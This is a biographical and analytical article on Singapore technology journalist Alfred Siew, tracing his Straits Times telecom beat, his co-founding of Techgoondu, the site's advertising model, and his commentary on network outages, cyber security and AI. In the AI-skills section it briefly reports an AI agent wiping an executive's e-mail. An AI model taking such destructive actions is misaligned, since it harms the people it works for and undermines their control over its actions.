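# Alfred Siew: from Straits Times technology correspondent to editor of Techgoondu

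## How did Alfred Siew go from The Straits Times to starting Techgoondu?

Alfred Siew, a Singapore technology journalist, was technology correspondent of The Straits Times, the country's main English-language daily newspaper, when he and two newspaper colleagues started the technology news site Techgoondu in June 2008. He is now the site's editor. His Techgoondu author page, *Alfred Siew*, lists about 2,300 articles. According to its short biography, he also works as a speaker and media instructor and runs his own technology and media consultancy.

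### The telecom beat

The Straits Times dates from 1845. In 2008, Singapore Press Holdings (SPH) published it along with The Business Times and newspapers in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, all of which now belong to SPH Media. Several people covered technology at The Straits Times. Grace Chng, who now writes for Techgoondu, edited its technology supplement, Digital Life, for nearly 19 years. On the news side, Irene Tham joined as a technology reporter in 2007. The beat came to include telecom companies, data privacy, cyber security, e-payments and smart cities, according to her Women's Forum speaker biography, *Irene Tham*.

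Siew's published biographies don't give the year he joined The Straits Times or any earlier job, and no other dated record does either. He was covering telecom there by July 2007. At the time, SingTel, which sold home broadband over telephone lines, and StarHub, which used its cable network, had about equal shares of the market and were competing on speed.

On 20 July 2007 Siew reported that SingTel had dropped out of the race for faster broadband for the time being. It no longer sold its fastest plan, 25 megabits per second (Mbps), separately. Existing subscribers could keep it for $125 a month, but new customers had to buy a $150 bundle that included cellphone calls. SingTel's next fastest plan ran at 10 Mbps, while StarHub had launched a 100 Mbps service the previous December. SingTel's chief executive for Singapore, Allen Lew, blamed low demand. He argued that speeds above 20 Mbps were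 "irrelevant" to most homes because 85 per cent of traffic went to overseas websites, which limited how fast anyone could download. Siew also reported StarHub's view that faster lines help homes with several computers. He noted that SingTel had been testing fibre optic cables for a year, and that using them would mean running new cables into homes.

The full text survives because a blogger copied it into a post, *Broadband 'speed race'?* (2007), within a week of publication, adding "way to go Alfred!" at the top. By then the story, about a niche product that cost more than $100 a month, had started an argument. In a letter in The Straits Times of 24 July, SingTel representative Peter Heng said there was no real need for a speed race, and StarHub's head of corporate communications, Jeannie Ong, wrote a reply. The blogger, who was ruder than either, argued that SingTel's telephone-line technology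 could reach only about 25 Mbps, so Lew was dismissing speeds that his company could not supply. The blogger also pointed out that a computer fetching data from five websites at once, at 20 Mbps each, would fill a 100 Mbps line. That seems right, and it means Lew's case holds only for a household that does one thing at a time.

Siew also covered gadgets. On 17 June 2008 The Straits Times opened its Home news pages with his story, bylined "Technology Correspondent", about touch-screen phones that Samsung, Garmin and HTC hoped would unseat Apple's iPhone. CommunicAsia, a telecom trade show in Singapore, began that day. On the next page, Tham wrote about a newcomer to the market for cheap internet calls, and another colleague, Serene Luo, wrote about Android, the phone software that Google had yet to release. Siew had started his own blog eight days earlier.

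### The lunch in Bishan

Siew (2014) gives the fullest account of how the blog began in *A new look at Techgoondu*, written six years later to mark a redesign of the site. In June 2008, he writes, his friend and fellow SPH journalist Ong Boon Kiat came up with the name Techgoondu over lunch at a Crystal Jade restaurant in Bishan, Singapore. A third SPH journalist, Oo Gin Lee, had talked before about writing a blog, and the three decided they might as well. They started it on WordPress the same day.

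"Goondu" is local slang for a fool. Siew says the name expressed their frustration at the time, and that they wanted to reach both geeks and "goondus", meaning people who call themselves idiots about technology and want only the gist of a story.

Siew and his colleagues were frustrated because they felt they were "dumbing down" their vocabulary too much for the newspapers. He recalled that senior editors wanted him to call broadband a "high-speed Internet service", even though more than half of Singapore had it. Golf reporters, he said, could write "birdie" without explaining the term.

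Siew had a point about the word "broadband". In October 2006 the government announced 5,000 public wireless hotspots with two years of free surfing. The press release, IMDA's *Government Works with Industry to Cover Country with 5,000 Wireless Hotspots* (2006), referred to extending "broadband access" beyond homes, offices and schools, as if the public already knew the term. (IMDA is today's telecom regulator and technology promotion agency.) The golf comparison is weaker, because people who don't follow golf can skip the sports pages, whereas Siew's touch-screen story ran in the general news, where readers had not gone looking for technology. And if "more than half" of the country had broadband, many people still did not.

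The rule did not always apply, either. In the blogger's copy of the July 2007 story, the first sentence uses "broadband service" without explaining it. Siew gives no date for the rule. He may have been remembering an older instruction, or one that only some editors enforced.

Oo's reports from Comex, a computer fair held that August, give some idea of what the three wanted to write instead. In *What's hot at Comex 2008 part 2*, Oo (2008) described going from booth to booth asking about Centrino 2, the laptop technology Intel had released the month before. One salesgirl gave him a blank look, another salesperson pointed to the wrong laptops, and none of them mentioned that Centrino 2 machines had two Wi-Fi radios, which let them use the less congested 5GHz networks. Oo explained this briefly before returning to television prices. He also told readers to haggle, since the placards had deliberately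 been left blank under the list price. Siew commented under the post that when he asked a promoter at a Dell booth about Centrino 2, the promoter told him they only sold Intel there.

### What the first posts said

The launch post, two short paragraphs dated 9 June 2008, does not mention the grievance. In *Introducing a tech news blog for geeks and goodus* (typo in the original), Siew (2008) wrote that "a few tech hacks in Singapore" shared a love of gizmos and gadgets. He promised readers the latest talk from "the best technology journalists from Singapore", but did not name the other journalists or the company that employed them.

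A little over an hour later, Siew published a second post, *3 days to go to PC Show* (Siew, 2008), which told bargain hunters that the best deal at the previous fair, in March, had been a one-terabyte hard disk for $199. A newspaper editor would not have needed to simplify any of it. The Straits Times also covered the PC Show, treating its takings as a sign that Singaporeans were still spending despite inflation.

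The launch post is timestamped 6:42 a.m., although the founders started the blog on the day they named it over lunch. If the timestamp is in Singapore time, the lunch was on an earlier day. If the new blog was still set to Greenwich time, the post went up at 2:42 p.m. in Singapore, possibly just after the lunch. Either reading fits Siew's account, which dates the lunch only to June.

Ong told the story much sooner, for the site's first birthday. In *We are ONE!*, Boon Kiat (2009) traced the site to "a few of us grumpy tech scribes" complaining about life over dim sum at the Crystal Jade in Junction 8, a Bishan shopping mall. This early account supports Siew's on the restaurant and shows that he did not add the bad mood in hindsight. The accounts differ slightly, in that Ong says the idea for the blog came from the lunch, while Siew says the blog was already being considered and got its name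 there.

Siew gave a more cheerful account of the site's origins in 2009 than in 2014. Commenting under Ong's post, he called it a labour of love, "less labour, mostly love", and said they started it because they had so much to say about technology, "whether this be Wi-Fi or hi-fi", and needed somewhere to say it. The two motives are compatible, and it would have been odd for them to attack their bosses' house style in a launch post while still on the payroll. But the specific complaint about editors and the word "broadband" comes from what Siew wrote in 2014.

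### Signing their names

Siew recalls that the three started the blog privately, with no plans to run advertisements or tell many people about it. They still signed their posts with their real names. He describes this as testing the waters. People still saw blogs as "underground", and he wanted to know how their bosses and the people they wrote about would react, and what readers would make of stories that appeared outside the newspapers.

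The blog put the three in an awkward position with their bosses, because they covered technology for SPH during the day and again on the blog in the evening, unedited and under the same bylines. Siew does not say whether any of them asked permission. Pseudonyms would have avoided the issue, but the three would have lost their one advantage over other gadget bloggers, which was that people in the industry already knew who they were.

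On 30 June, three weeks after its launch, Techgoondu moved to its own web address. In *Welcome to the new Techgoondu*, Siew (2008) admitted that the team had not expected to move so soon, but the blog had been getting some traffic, mostly from friends and colleagues in the industry. Another blog, the Media Slut, had picked it up the week before. The audience was modest, but these were the people most likely to mention the blog to an editor. Siew says that he never found out what the bosses thought.

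### Three founders

Siew co-founded Techgoondu. He wrote the first posts and is still there, but by his own account Oo had raised the idea of a blog and Ong found the name. Techgoondu's *Advertise with us* page likewise says that three technology journalists started the site in 2008.

Siew's two co-founders, Ong and Oo, also wrote for Techgoondu. Of 20 consecutive posts between 28 August and 28 September 2008, Siew wrote nine, Ong and Oo wrote three each, and two other contributors wrote the remaining five. All three founders were still posting the following spring. Of 20 posts between 16 March and 7 April 2009, Siew wrote seven, Ong four and Oo one.

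Even three founders may be a slight undercount. In Techgoondu's *Tech innovation is alive in Singapore* (December 2008), another contributor, a freelancer who had worked as a reporter and in public relations, wrote of having helped to "set up and run this site". That might mean the June launch or only the work of the months after it. The site's biography page is vaguer, crediting "technology journalists and ex-journalists", which covers more people than three serving SPH staff. Only Siew's account names the founders individually, and nobody seems to have disputed it. Oo himself commented under it to congratulate "Alf and team" on the new format.

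The other two continued their careers in newspapers or media. Ong was at The Business Times in March 2009, when *Another Goondu site is birthed* (Boon Kiat, 2009) announced Musicgoondu, a music blog he was starting with a colleague there. Oo, a former technology editor of The Straits Times, later launched a public relations firm, Gloo PR, according to *Former PayPal Comms Head Yvonne Koh Joins Singapore Boutique* (Holmes Report, 2019).

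### Leaving the paper

Siew left early and may have been the first to go. He writes that he left his job as technology correspondent "a few months after Techgoondu was born", and that this is why he never heard how the bosses took it. He doesn't give the date or his reason for leaving.

On 27 September 2008, page 2 of The Straits Times listed things to read on the paper's website, including a piece in which Siew "calculates the effect" of US$10 million raised to the power of 100. This listing, 110 days after the launch post, is the latest dated evidence of him at the paper. It doesn't establish his last day, since he may have stayed for weeks afterwards, or the website may have carried the piece after he resigned. But it is consistent with "a few months". It also suggests that he wrote for both publications throughout that summer, since he had covered the debut of the first Android phone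 on Techgoondu three days earlier.

In the same issue, Chua Hian Hou reported the biggest news on Siew's old beat. A consortium including SingTel and SPH, Siew's employer, had won the bid for a national broadband network with speeds of at least one gigabit per second. This put SPH in the telecom business that Siew covered. No evidence links this to his departure, and by April 2009 he was writing commentary on the network for Techgoondu. That June, when Ong asked the site's writers for their highlights of the past year, Siew's list included the death knell of the newspaper firms. He said print was not dead, "but newspaper as a vehicle for news is".

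## How did Techgoondu become a business, and what standing does it have?

When Techgoondu turned one in June 2009, Siew had left The Straits Times, but the site was still a side project. In the birthday post, Ong, writing as Boon Kiat, described it as an alternative to the day job. Five writers, including Siew and Ong, picked their highlights of the year, and Siew commented that thousands of people were reading them.

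The writers had organised at least one event by then. In a comment on the same post, a reader named Hong Ting thanked them for a start-up session where 2359 Media, a young Singapore location-based services company, had made its first public pitch. There is no sign that they earned money from the session.

In July 2014, when he announced Techgoondu's redesign, Siew wrote that a privately owned company now published the site, and he thanked its advertisers. He didn't name the company or say when the advertising began. Today the publisher is Goondu Media Pte Ltd, a private company registered in Singapore. If Siew meant that company, it was formed between June 2008 and July 2014. The site doesn't say when the company was formed or who owns it, but Singapore's company register would narrow down the date and identify the shareholders.

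### UNWIRED

The best-documented venture from those years is UNWIRED, a wireless industry conference that Siew organised twice. The first was on 27 May 2010 at Singapore Management University (SMU). Siew (2010), in *Thanks for making UNWIRED 2010 a success!*, put the turnout at about 160, including speakers and media. Chan Chi-Loong (2010), a Techgoondu writer who moderated one of the panels, counted only people who had registered, and put their number at "over a hundred-odd" in *Unwired 2010 post-mortem (Part I)*. The two figures are consistent if a few dozen of those present were speakers and press.

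Samsung, Microsoft and Nokia Siemens Networks sponsored the event. Tan Geok Leng, chief technology officer of the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), the regulator that preceded IMDA, spoke about the country's wireless industry. According to Siew, The Business Times ran a story mostly about Tan's speech.

Chan's panel had speakers from Microsoft, Samsung, Skype and the mobile operator M1. An audience member asked which phone platform a start-up with few developers should build for first. This was a hard question in 2010, when the iPhone, Android, Symbian and Windows Mobile were all competing. M1 and Samsung answered, in effect, that they would share their market figures with anyone who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Samsung's Winston Goh was more forthcoming about the Omnia, a high-end phone. Samsung had promoted it heavily in Singapore in 2008, although the company's market research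 favoured cheaper models, and it outsold every other Samsung phone there that year.

The second conference took place on the afternoon of 26 May 2011 in a ballroom at the Amara Hotel. Siew (2011) promised three panels and no "death by Powerpoint" in his announcement, *Industry leaders to discuss LTE/4G, mobile cloud and next-gen OSes at UNWIRED*. One of his questions for the telecom companies was whether they could charge more for a reliable 4G connection or would end up as "dumb pipes" that carried other companies' services at a flat rate.

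Khoong Hock Yun, an assistant chief executive of IDA, opened the afternoon. Much of his speech was a general survey of IDA programmes, but some of it mattered to the people in the room. Khoong (2011), in *Opening Speech By Khoong Hock Yun*, said IDA would reallocate two bands of radio spectrum for 4G as early as the following year, and had already let the three mobile operators use their existing bands for it. Managers from two of those operators, SingTel and StarHub, were on the first panel. Lau (2011), in *Top executives from the wireless and mobile industry take the hot seat*, reported for Techgoondu that StarHub's speaker thought 4G was held back by a lack of phones that could use it, while SingTel's also stressed the need for a regulatory environment.

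UNWIRED seems to have been Siew's own venture more than the site's. Chan called it Techgoondu's first independent event, but Siew wrote as "the organiser", and his announcement the next year listed Techgoondu only as "official online media". The sponsors' money may therefore not have gone through the site's accounts. Lau ended with "See you next year!", but Siew's biography on the site now refers to the conference in the past tense.

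Both years show that Siew had good access to the industry and its regulator. Chan noted that six weeks before the first conference nobody had heard of it, and Siew still got three large sponsors and a senior official. He had covered many of these companies for The Straits Times, so he probably brought the contacts with him. The turnout is weak evidence of how many people read Techgoondu, because IDA, the university and five industry associations helped promote the first conference, and some of the audience may have come through them without having seen the site. Khoong's speech mentions neither Siew nor Techgoondu.

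### The 2014 redesign and the audience

All of Techgoondu's readership figures come from the site itself. The earliest is for 2010, when Siew (2010) reported in *Happy New Year to all Techgoondu readers!* that interest in tablets and smartphones had pushed the site to more than 5,000 "unique views" a day at its peak. Because that figure is for a peak day, it can't be used to calculate a monthly total.

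When the site was redesigned in July 2014, Siew reported about 100,000 views a month, which he called "a modest number". He said the readers ranged from consumers to IT managers and government decision makers, and cited as evidence the "praise and brickbats" the site often got. Such feedback shows that people read the site, but not who they were.

He also planned more coverage of enterprise computing (the systems that companies buy), mainly data analytics, security and mobility. A new section called Techgoondu Think would carry longer pieces on trends, alongside the existing interviews with technology leaders, and both still exist.

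Siew asked readers for their views on Techgoondu's new design and offered a Xiaomi phone for the best answer. The winner, Danial Helmi, sent marked-up screenshots and compared the homepage with that of The Verge, a large American technology site, to show that too many elements were competing for attention. He also pointed out that vertical photographs left big blank spaces on the page. Siew (2014) published the criticism in *Tough critique of Techgoondu site wins reader Xiaomi Redmi Note prize* and promised to fix the photographs. Another reader, Lee Sze Yong, liked the local perspective in the do-it-yourself articles and commentaries.

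Techgoondu's *Media Kit 2024-2025*, a brochure for advertisers, lists 120,000 page views and 30,000 users in a regular month, and 280,000 page views and 82,000 users in the highest. If these figures are comparable with the 2014 count, regular traffic had grown by only about a fifth in ten years. The latest dated figure, on the Techgoondu advertising page, is 35,000 to 67,000 readers a month in 2026.

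The 2026 figure comes from Google Analytics, which mostly counts browsers and devices, so a person who reads the site on a phone and a laptop may well count twice. Even the top of the range would equal only about one per cent of Singapore's population of roughly six million, and some of the readers live in the United States, Britain, Australia, Malaysia or India. Techgoondu is a small publication by traffic, and its case to advertisers relies more on who reads it. The media kit claims an audience of "tech-savvy consumers" and professionals in IT, telecom and financial technology.

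### The people who write it

Techgoondu's biography page lists five people. The best known besides Siew is Grace Chng, who was a key technology writer at The Straits Times for more than three decades. She co-founded the supplement Computer Times and edited it after it was renamed Digital Life. She also edited *Intelligent Island*, a book about how Singapore developed its technology industry.

Tao Ai Lei used to edit Asia Computer Weekly, a regional trade paper. Wilson Wong, a self-taught photographer who runs a photography group with more than 1,500 members, reviews cameras. Yap Hui Bin, a web marketing project manager, reviews games, as she did for Digital Life for about a decade. Wong and Yap were both writing for the site by May 2015, so the team has been fairly stable. However, Siew is the only one of the five birthday contributors of 2009 still on the list.

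Three of the five, Siew, Chng and Yap, have written for The Straits Times or its supplement. Much of the experience at Techgoondu comes from people who used to work or freelance for the paper. Siew also writes much of the copy, with roughly 2,300 articles since June 2008, or between two and three a week for 18 years.

The biography page doesn't name the consultancy, clients or courses involved in Siew's other work as a speaker, media instructor and consultant. It is unclear whether the consultancy is Goondu Media or a separate business. Readers therefore can't check whether he advises any company he writes about, though there is no evidence that he does.

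### What advertisers pay for

Techgoondu is free to read and mainly sells banner advertising and sponsored articles. A banner across the top of every page costs US$1,000 a month, and a sponsored article costs US$2,000, or US$7,000 for a series of four. Longer contracts get discounts, and Goondu Media publishes no accounts, so it is unknown how much of its income comes from each. The Techgoondu media kit also lists roundtables for senior executives, events for readers, and contests and giveaways on social media. Siew is both the editor and the advertising contact, which is common at a very small publication but would be unusual at a newspaper.

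According to Techgoondu's media kit, the advertiser pays for and owns a sponsored article, chooses the angle, vets the copy and can reuse the piece elsewhere. The site promises to label it "Brought to you by…" or "In partnership with…".

A recent example is Techgoondu's *Ready Server tests full-immersion cooling as compute demand grows* (2026). Ready Server, a Singapore web hosting company, had started cooling some of its servers in a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. The article is headed "In partnership with Ready Server" and tagged "sponsored" at the bottom, but otherwise it reads much like an ordinary feature and is quite informative. Before a server goes in, for instance, staff have to replace the thermal paste and the fans with thin metal foil, and may have to peel off paper labels that the liquid would break down. Immersion can also void the manufacturer's warranty,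 so the company uses machines that have already run for two years and have less warranty left.

But the article quotes only Ready Server's director, Alan Woo, and its photographs come from the company. It gives no measured electricity savings, and no competing host or independent engineer comments on whether the method is worth the effort. A reporter would normally have asked for measurements and outside comment, which an advertiser has no reason to seek.

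Techgoondu was labelling sponsored articles by May 2015, when it ran one on the future of television marked "Brought to you by BroadcastAsia2015", a trade show. Bylines can also help identify sponsored posts. All 20 posts on one page of the site's "sponsored" tag appear under the name Techgoondu rather than a staff journalist's, while Siew's own articles, including reviews, carry his name.

The labelling system has a weakness in article lists, where readers see only a headline, a byline and a line or two of summary. On Techgoondu's page for articles under the house byline, which had reached 247 articles by about the first half of 2025, none of the 20 summaries shows a label. One headline there pairs the question "Looking for the best AI flagship phone?" with a suggestion to check out a model from Honor. Readers could easily mistake it for a review's verdict unless they open the article or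 know what the house byline usually means.

Those lists also suggest why the 2014 plan to write more about enterprise computing made commercial sense. Only three of the 20 tagged posts are about phones, and most of the rest cover subjects such as data centres, 6G networks, oscilloscopes and factory test equipment. An oscilloscope maker has little use for a mass audience, but may find it well worth US$2,000 to reach a few hundred engineers.

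Techgoondu discloses less about loaned products and travel. On its biography page, it invites companies to "show us your newfangled gizmos", but neither that page nor the advertising page has a policy on whether reviewers keep the products or on trips that companies pay for. Individual articles can still carry their own disclosures, and a missing policy is not evidence of a hidden arrangement, but it leaves readers to judge case by case.

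### Independent of whom?

In its media kit, Techgoondu says its mission is to be an "unbiased, independent and trusted source of news". In the plainest sense, "independent" means that no larger media group, technology company or government body owns the publication. Techgoondu appears to meet that definition, since it describes its publisher only as a private company and there is no sign of a parent company.

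This sets it apart from two other places where Singaporeans read about technology. The Straits Times has its own technology desk inside SPH Media, the successor to Siew's old employer. When Irene Tham was the paper's technology editor in 2019, her Women's Forum biography listed several front-page exclusives, including one on the company chosen to bring a single e-payment system to 12,000 food stalls. Her 2016 story that public servants' computers would lose internet access won an in-house story of the year award. Tech in Asia, which covers start-ups across the region, began as an independent publication. SPH Media later bought it, and it now has a partnership with The Business Times, according to SMU, where its founder, Willis Wee, studied.

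A closer comparison is tech360.tv, whose *About Us* page describes the site as "self-funded", with a small team and no corporate shareholders to please. The page also says the site uses AI in editorial and production work under its editors' supervision, and it invites brands to become partners.

Techgoondu has no parent company to please, but its known income depends on the technology industry, and the companies that buy its banners and articles are largely the kind it reports on. HP is the subject of one of the sponsored posts, for example, and Siew reviews HP laptops under his own name. Samsung and Microsoft sponsored UNWIRED in 2010 and had speakers on Chan's panel. Tellabs, a network equipment maker, was a main sponsor in 2011 and had a speaker on the 4G panel. Trade publications generally work this way, and there is no evidence that a sponsor has changed a Techgoondu review or had a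 story dropped. Still, losing one phone maker's advertising would probably hurt Techgoondu more than a general newspaper, which can also sell subscriptions, and advertisements to supermarkets and property developers. tech360.tv may be in much the same position as Techgoondu.

### Recognition from outside

Companies have noticed the site. At the end of 2010, Techgoondu published Motorola's reply to one of its stories, in which the company insisted that its Defy handset was "upgradeable". Five months later, Spiros Nikolakopoulos, Motorola's vice-president for mobile devices in Asia, sat on a panel at UNWIRED, which suggests the disagreement did little harm. Chng's decision to write for the site after three decades at the country's main newspaper is also an endorsement from someone who knows the field well.

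Formal recognition is much harder to find. The media kit is a brochure for advertisers, where a publisher would list its awards, but it mentions only those Techgoondu gives to products it has reviewed, and none that it has won. It also doesn't quote other media citing the site's reporting. Siew's biography calls him a speaker but lists no talks, panels or broadcasts. The only press coverage he pointed to for UNWIRED is the 2010 Business Times story, which he described as mostly about what the man from IDA had said.

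## What does Siew report and argue at Techgoondu, including about AI?

Siew still covers telecom, his old newspaper beat. He also writes about cybersecurity, government technology, the computing systems that companies buy and many gadgets. AI now comes up in his coverage of all these subjects. The word "AI" appears in 18 of 39 headlines in two runs of articles from 2026 on his Techgoondu author page, compared with none of 38 in two similar runs from around the start and end of 2013. Product names account for some of the increase. One of the 18 headlines is about a wine chiller with an AI sommelier, and another is for a review of the LG OLED evo AI C6 television.

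### News, reviews, interviews and commentary

Siew's news reports are mostly short and tend to start from an announcement. In mid-2026, for example, he reported that Singapore had picked four operators (Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and STT GDC) to add 200 megawatts of data centre capacity.

Reviews make up 11 of the 39 headlines from 2026. Siew often covers a product twice, first as news and then as a review. He reported the launch of Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 8, a folding phone, and later reviewed it, writing that its new shape "works wonders". None of the 11 headlines is harsh, and any complaints in them are about the price or how little has changed since the last model. That may be because he mostly reviews expensive products from established brands, which are seldom bad. He can be harsher about a service he already uses or knows well. According to a 2024 headline on his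 author page, StarHub's television box "is slow and pushes unskippable ads" after a software "upgrade".

Siew labels his interviews "Q&A". The five in the 2026 lists are with Canon, NEC, AMD, Ericsson and Mimecast. The interviewees know their subject, but most of the interviews are about something the company sells. Canon, which makes printers, warned that unguarded printers let hackers in, and Ericsson, which makes 5G equipment, said 5G had done a good job.

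Siew's commentary is harder to spot than it used to be. In 2013 he often began headlines with the word "Commentary". His more recent opinion pieces tend to carry only the tag "think" at the bottom, so readers have to identify them by their wording. One from August 2026, on who is to blame when an AI agent misbehaves, says in its headline that businesses "should prepare to answer for their actions".

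### Network failures

In January 2013, M1, the smallest of Singapore's three mobile operators, lost much of its service for about three days after contractors upgrading equipment at 3 a.m. set off a water sprinkler. About 48 hours into the outage, Siew argued in *M1's 3G downtime* (2013) that it was time to think beyond fines and find the root cause. He wondered whether the operators could cope with running 2G, 3G and 4G networks at once, and said little backup was a sign of poor planning.

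He also suggested that the three rival mobile operators carry one another's calls and texts in an emergency, with the regulator, IDA, bringing them together. He pointed out that they already carried traffic for overseas visitors, and that when an earthquake cut undersea cables off Taiwan in 2006, companies with spare capacity had sold it at steep prices to those without.

IDA (2013) fined M1 S$1.5 million that October, blaming poor electrical installation practices and inadequate risk assessment. Siew's worry about the complexity of running three networks fits M1's next big failure better. In February 2014 its software stopped letting phones authenticate themselves, and their repeated attempts clogged the customer database for more than five hours. M1 said its network had become more complex, but Siew (2014), in *M1 to appoint independent expert to review mobile network*, rejected that excuse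 because M1's bigger rivals handled more traffic. He wrote that nobody could guarantee a network that never failed, but that M1 now had to show a period of sustained uptime.

A week after the M1 fine, a fire at a SingTel exchange cut off broadband, phones, pay-TV and some cash machines. Siew (2013), in *SingTel fire*, called on the regulator, IDA, to extend its planned audits of mobile networks to critical sites like that exchange. The next day he reported, in *IDA to audit critical telecom networks for "systemic resilience"* (2013), that IDA would widen its review in much the same way. There is no sign that his article influenced the decision, and the fire was reason enough for it. Siew didn't ask for a complete spare network. He estimated that a second set of cables and equipment would more than double the cost, and doubted that users would want to pay.

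Thirteen years after the M1 outage, Siew put more of the burden of dealing with outages on customers. On 16 March 2026, Singtel had an outage of more than eight hours. Shops' payment terminals stopped working and ride-hailing drivers couldn't pick up passengers. A smaller outage followed the next day, which Singtel said was unrelated. In *Latest Singtel network disruptions raise the need for backup mobile links*, Siew (2026) argued that two unrelated causes meant more than one point of failure, and raised questions about how well Singtel managed its network. He hoped the company would learn from the episode and noted that its recent uptime had been close to 100 per cent, but he demanded nothing specific of Singtel or the regulator. He advised drivers and shopkeepers to buy a second SIM card on another network, for which plans start at under S$10 a month.

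This is the 2013 idea of using a rival's network as a backup, except that customers now have to arrange and pay for it themselves. The advice is practical and fits his old point about cost, since only people who need the backup pay for it. But it doesn't help when people depend on someone else's device. A shopper with two SIM cards still can't pay by card if the shop's terminal has only one and that network is down, and a passenger can't control whether the driver's phone has a backup.

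Singapore Law Watch's *Telco resilience regulations under review following Singtel outages in March* reports that Melvin Yong, a member of parliament, wanted stricter resilience benchmarks. He also asked whether the regulator would require operators to test their failover systems, which take over when equipment breaks, under peak or adverse conditions. The minister, Josephine Teo, replied that the investigations might show where such testing was inadequate. Siew was asking for something similar in 2013.

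He may not have changed his mind about regulation. He wrote the short 2026 article within two days of the first outage, when nobody had explained the cause and the regulator had already threatened strong action. Techgoondu had also given similar advice during the pandemic, when its *M1 outage in Singapore a reminder of challenges of remote working* (2020) said operators had a "special responsibility" to keep the internet running but told the public to be ready for disruptions too.

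### Hacking and leaked data

Siew's best-argued piece on security came out in November 2013, after hackers had attacked a series of Singapore websites. Police had charged one suspect and were questioning five more. In *Singapore hacking cases show importance of deep infocomm expertise*, Siew (2013) focused more on whether the country could withstand a serious attack, perhaps by a foreign government, than on the suspects. He wrote that only one per cent of the country's infocomm professionals were security experts.

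He blamed the direction the industry had taken. In 2006 the government had set out to produce "techno-strategists", who manage projects for clients, and "technologists", who do advanced research. Siew thought the industry lacked people who had started out running mail servers and installing patches. Companies treated that work as a dead end and outsourced it to the cheapest vendor, and universities neglected technical skill in favour of business savvy. He argued that nobody can secure a server without first knowing how to run it. He wanted more people to do such work early in their careers, and said that defending sensitive national systems might need a "Singaporean core".

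Apart from the one per cent figure, the article has little data, and Siew doesn't show that any of the hacked sites was badly run or outsourced. A reader named Henry objected in the comments that preventing a hack is almost impossible, however skilled the staff. That is true of a determined attacker, but it doesn't really answer Siew's argument, because skilled staff can still close the easy routes and limit the damage.

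The government moved in the direction he wanted. Techgoondu's *Singapore government tightens up cyber security after recent attacks* (2014) reported that each agency would have a chief information security officer and that there would be a new push to train specialists. Two years later, the prime minister unveiled a broader national plan. In *As it beefs up cyber security, Singapore has to be ready for the worst*, Siew (2016) called the plan timely and said the country had to be safe if it wanted to be "smart".

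On 3 July 2026, Siew covered a data breach in *Data for 70,000 people compromised in Singapore after government test system exposed* (Siew, 2026). The Singapore Land Authority had found that outsiders had got into a test system that was meant to hold only mock and anonymised data but contained the real names, identity card numbers and past property addresses of about 70,000 people. The data set dated back to 1998, and IBM managed the cloud system that held it. Siew also reported the authority's assurance that its live systems were safe, and a warning from the national cyber security agency that hackers with AI tools could exploit a flaw within hours or even minutes.

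He made no demands of IBM or the government. But this was a same-day news report and the 2013 article was commentary, so the contrast is weak evidence that his views have changed. He didn't connect the case to his old argument, though it would have suited it well, since an outside vendor ran the system and for years nobody seems to have noticed what was in the data. He was also rather kind to the authorities when he wrote that Singapore had largely kept out high-profile incidents since the theft of 1.5 million people's data in 2018. In his Singtel article that March, he had mentioned a China-linked group that was said to have taken technical data from the country's telecom networks the year before.

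### AI gadgets

In February 2024, PC makers hoped that "AI PCs" would end a sales slump, and phone makers were selling "AI phones". Siew (2024), in *AI this, AI that*, argued that both would be hard to sell until their makers could explain what they were for. He admitted that Techgoondu had been writing about these gadgets too.

One problem was that the term "AI PC" had no firm definition. It usually meant a computer with a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for AI tasks, but Huawei had been promoting an NPU in its phones since 2017, and ordinary graphics chips already improved video calls. Siew credited Samsung's Galaxy S24 with making some features easy to use, such as live translation of phone calls and searching for an object by circling it, but he expected other phones to catch up. The best-known AI tools, such as ChatGPT, ran in a web browser on any computer, so he questioned paying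 more for hardware to use them.

Siew relied on his knowledge of the products and on two analysts for evidence. Bryan Ma of the research firm IDC thought developers would need "a number of years" to find a use that people couldn't do without. Ben Wood of CCS Insight supplied the phrase "AI fatigue". The article makes a good case that the marketing was confusing, but without sales figures or surveys of buyers, it doesn't show that the marketing put anyone off.

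The best reply to Siew draws on his own concessions that AI on the device is faster and keeps photos and recordings off the internet, and that online AI would not stay free for long. If online services start charging, or if people care more about privacy, a capable laptop chip becomes worth paying for. And if AI features spread to every phone, as he predicted, phone makers lose a selling point, but their customers still get the features.

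### AI skills

Two years later, Siew wrote about Singapore's February 2026 Budget, which pushed hard for AI skills. The prime minister would head an AI council, whole industries would get help to adopt the technology, and people who took selected courses would get premium AI tools. In *AI skills in Singapore should unlock the future*, Siew (2026) called the approach "the right one". But he disputed the idea, popular on social media and among technology executives, that AI was about to make most skills worthless. One of those executives, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, expected AI to automate virtually all white-collar tasks within 18 months.

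Siew thought generic courses would quickly become outdated, and wrote, "Forget learning how to prompt." He argued that workers should learn to use AI with the data they handle every day, such as their company's customer and sales records, and to look for where it goes wrong. His main reason was that even when an AI makes suggestions or carries out a command, a person has to be responsible for the result, and so has to be able to explain how the AI helped them reach a decision.

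He gave several examples of AI falling short. Software engineers praised Anthropic's Claude for checking code, but an expert still had to know where to look. Amateurs who tried "vibe coding", or building programs by describing them to an AI, usually ended up with a fun hobby rather than something a business could use. An AI agent had wiped a top AI executive's e-mail. When Siew asked AI to fix the width of images on the Techgoondu website, it gave impressively detailed instructions, but they stretched the layout. These are anecdotes, and he gave no figure to support his claim that most AI deployments fail.

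Some of them are already becoming dated. In February he asked whether readers would trust an AI to manage their cyber defences, and in October he reported that the Singapore government was getting AI tools from Google to fix weaknesses in online systems. Coding tools have improved quickly too. His argument about accountability holds up better, because someone has to answer for the work however good the tool is. But checking gets harder as the AI takes on more, and Siew didn't say how one person can check work they could not have done themselves.

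A stronger objection is that he was aiming too low, since nearly everything he wanted people to learn would make them better users of AI. A Bloomberg report carried by The Star the following month, *Singapore must train more people to build AI, top official says* (2026), described the country's challenge as developing enough people who can build AI systems, and not simply training workers to use them. Singapore already has its own language model for the region, SEA-LION. Training users doesn't conflict with training builders, since a bank needs far more people who can check an AI's work than people who can build one. But a national plan has to divide its money between the two, and Siew's article gives no guidance on how to do that.

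### AI as business news

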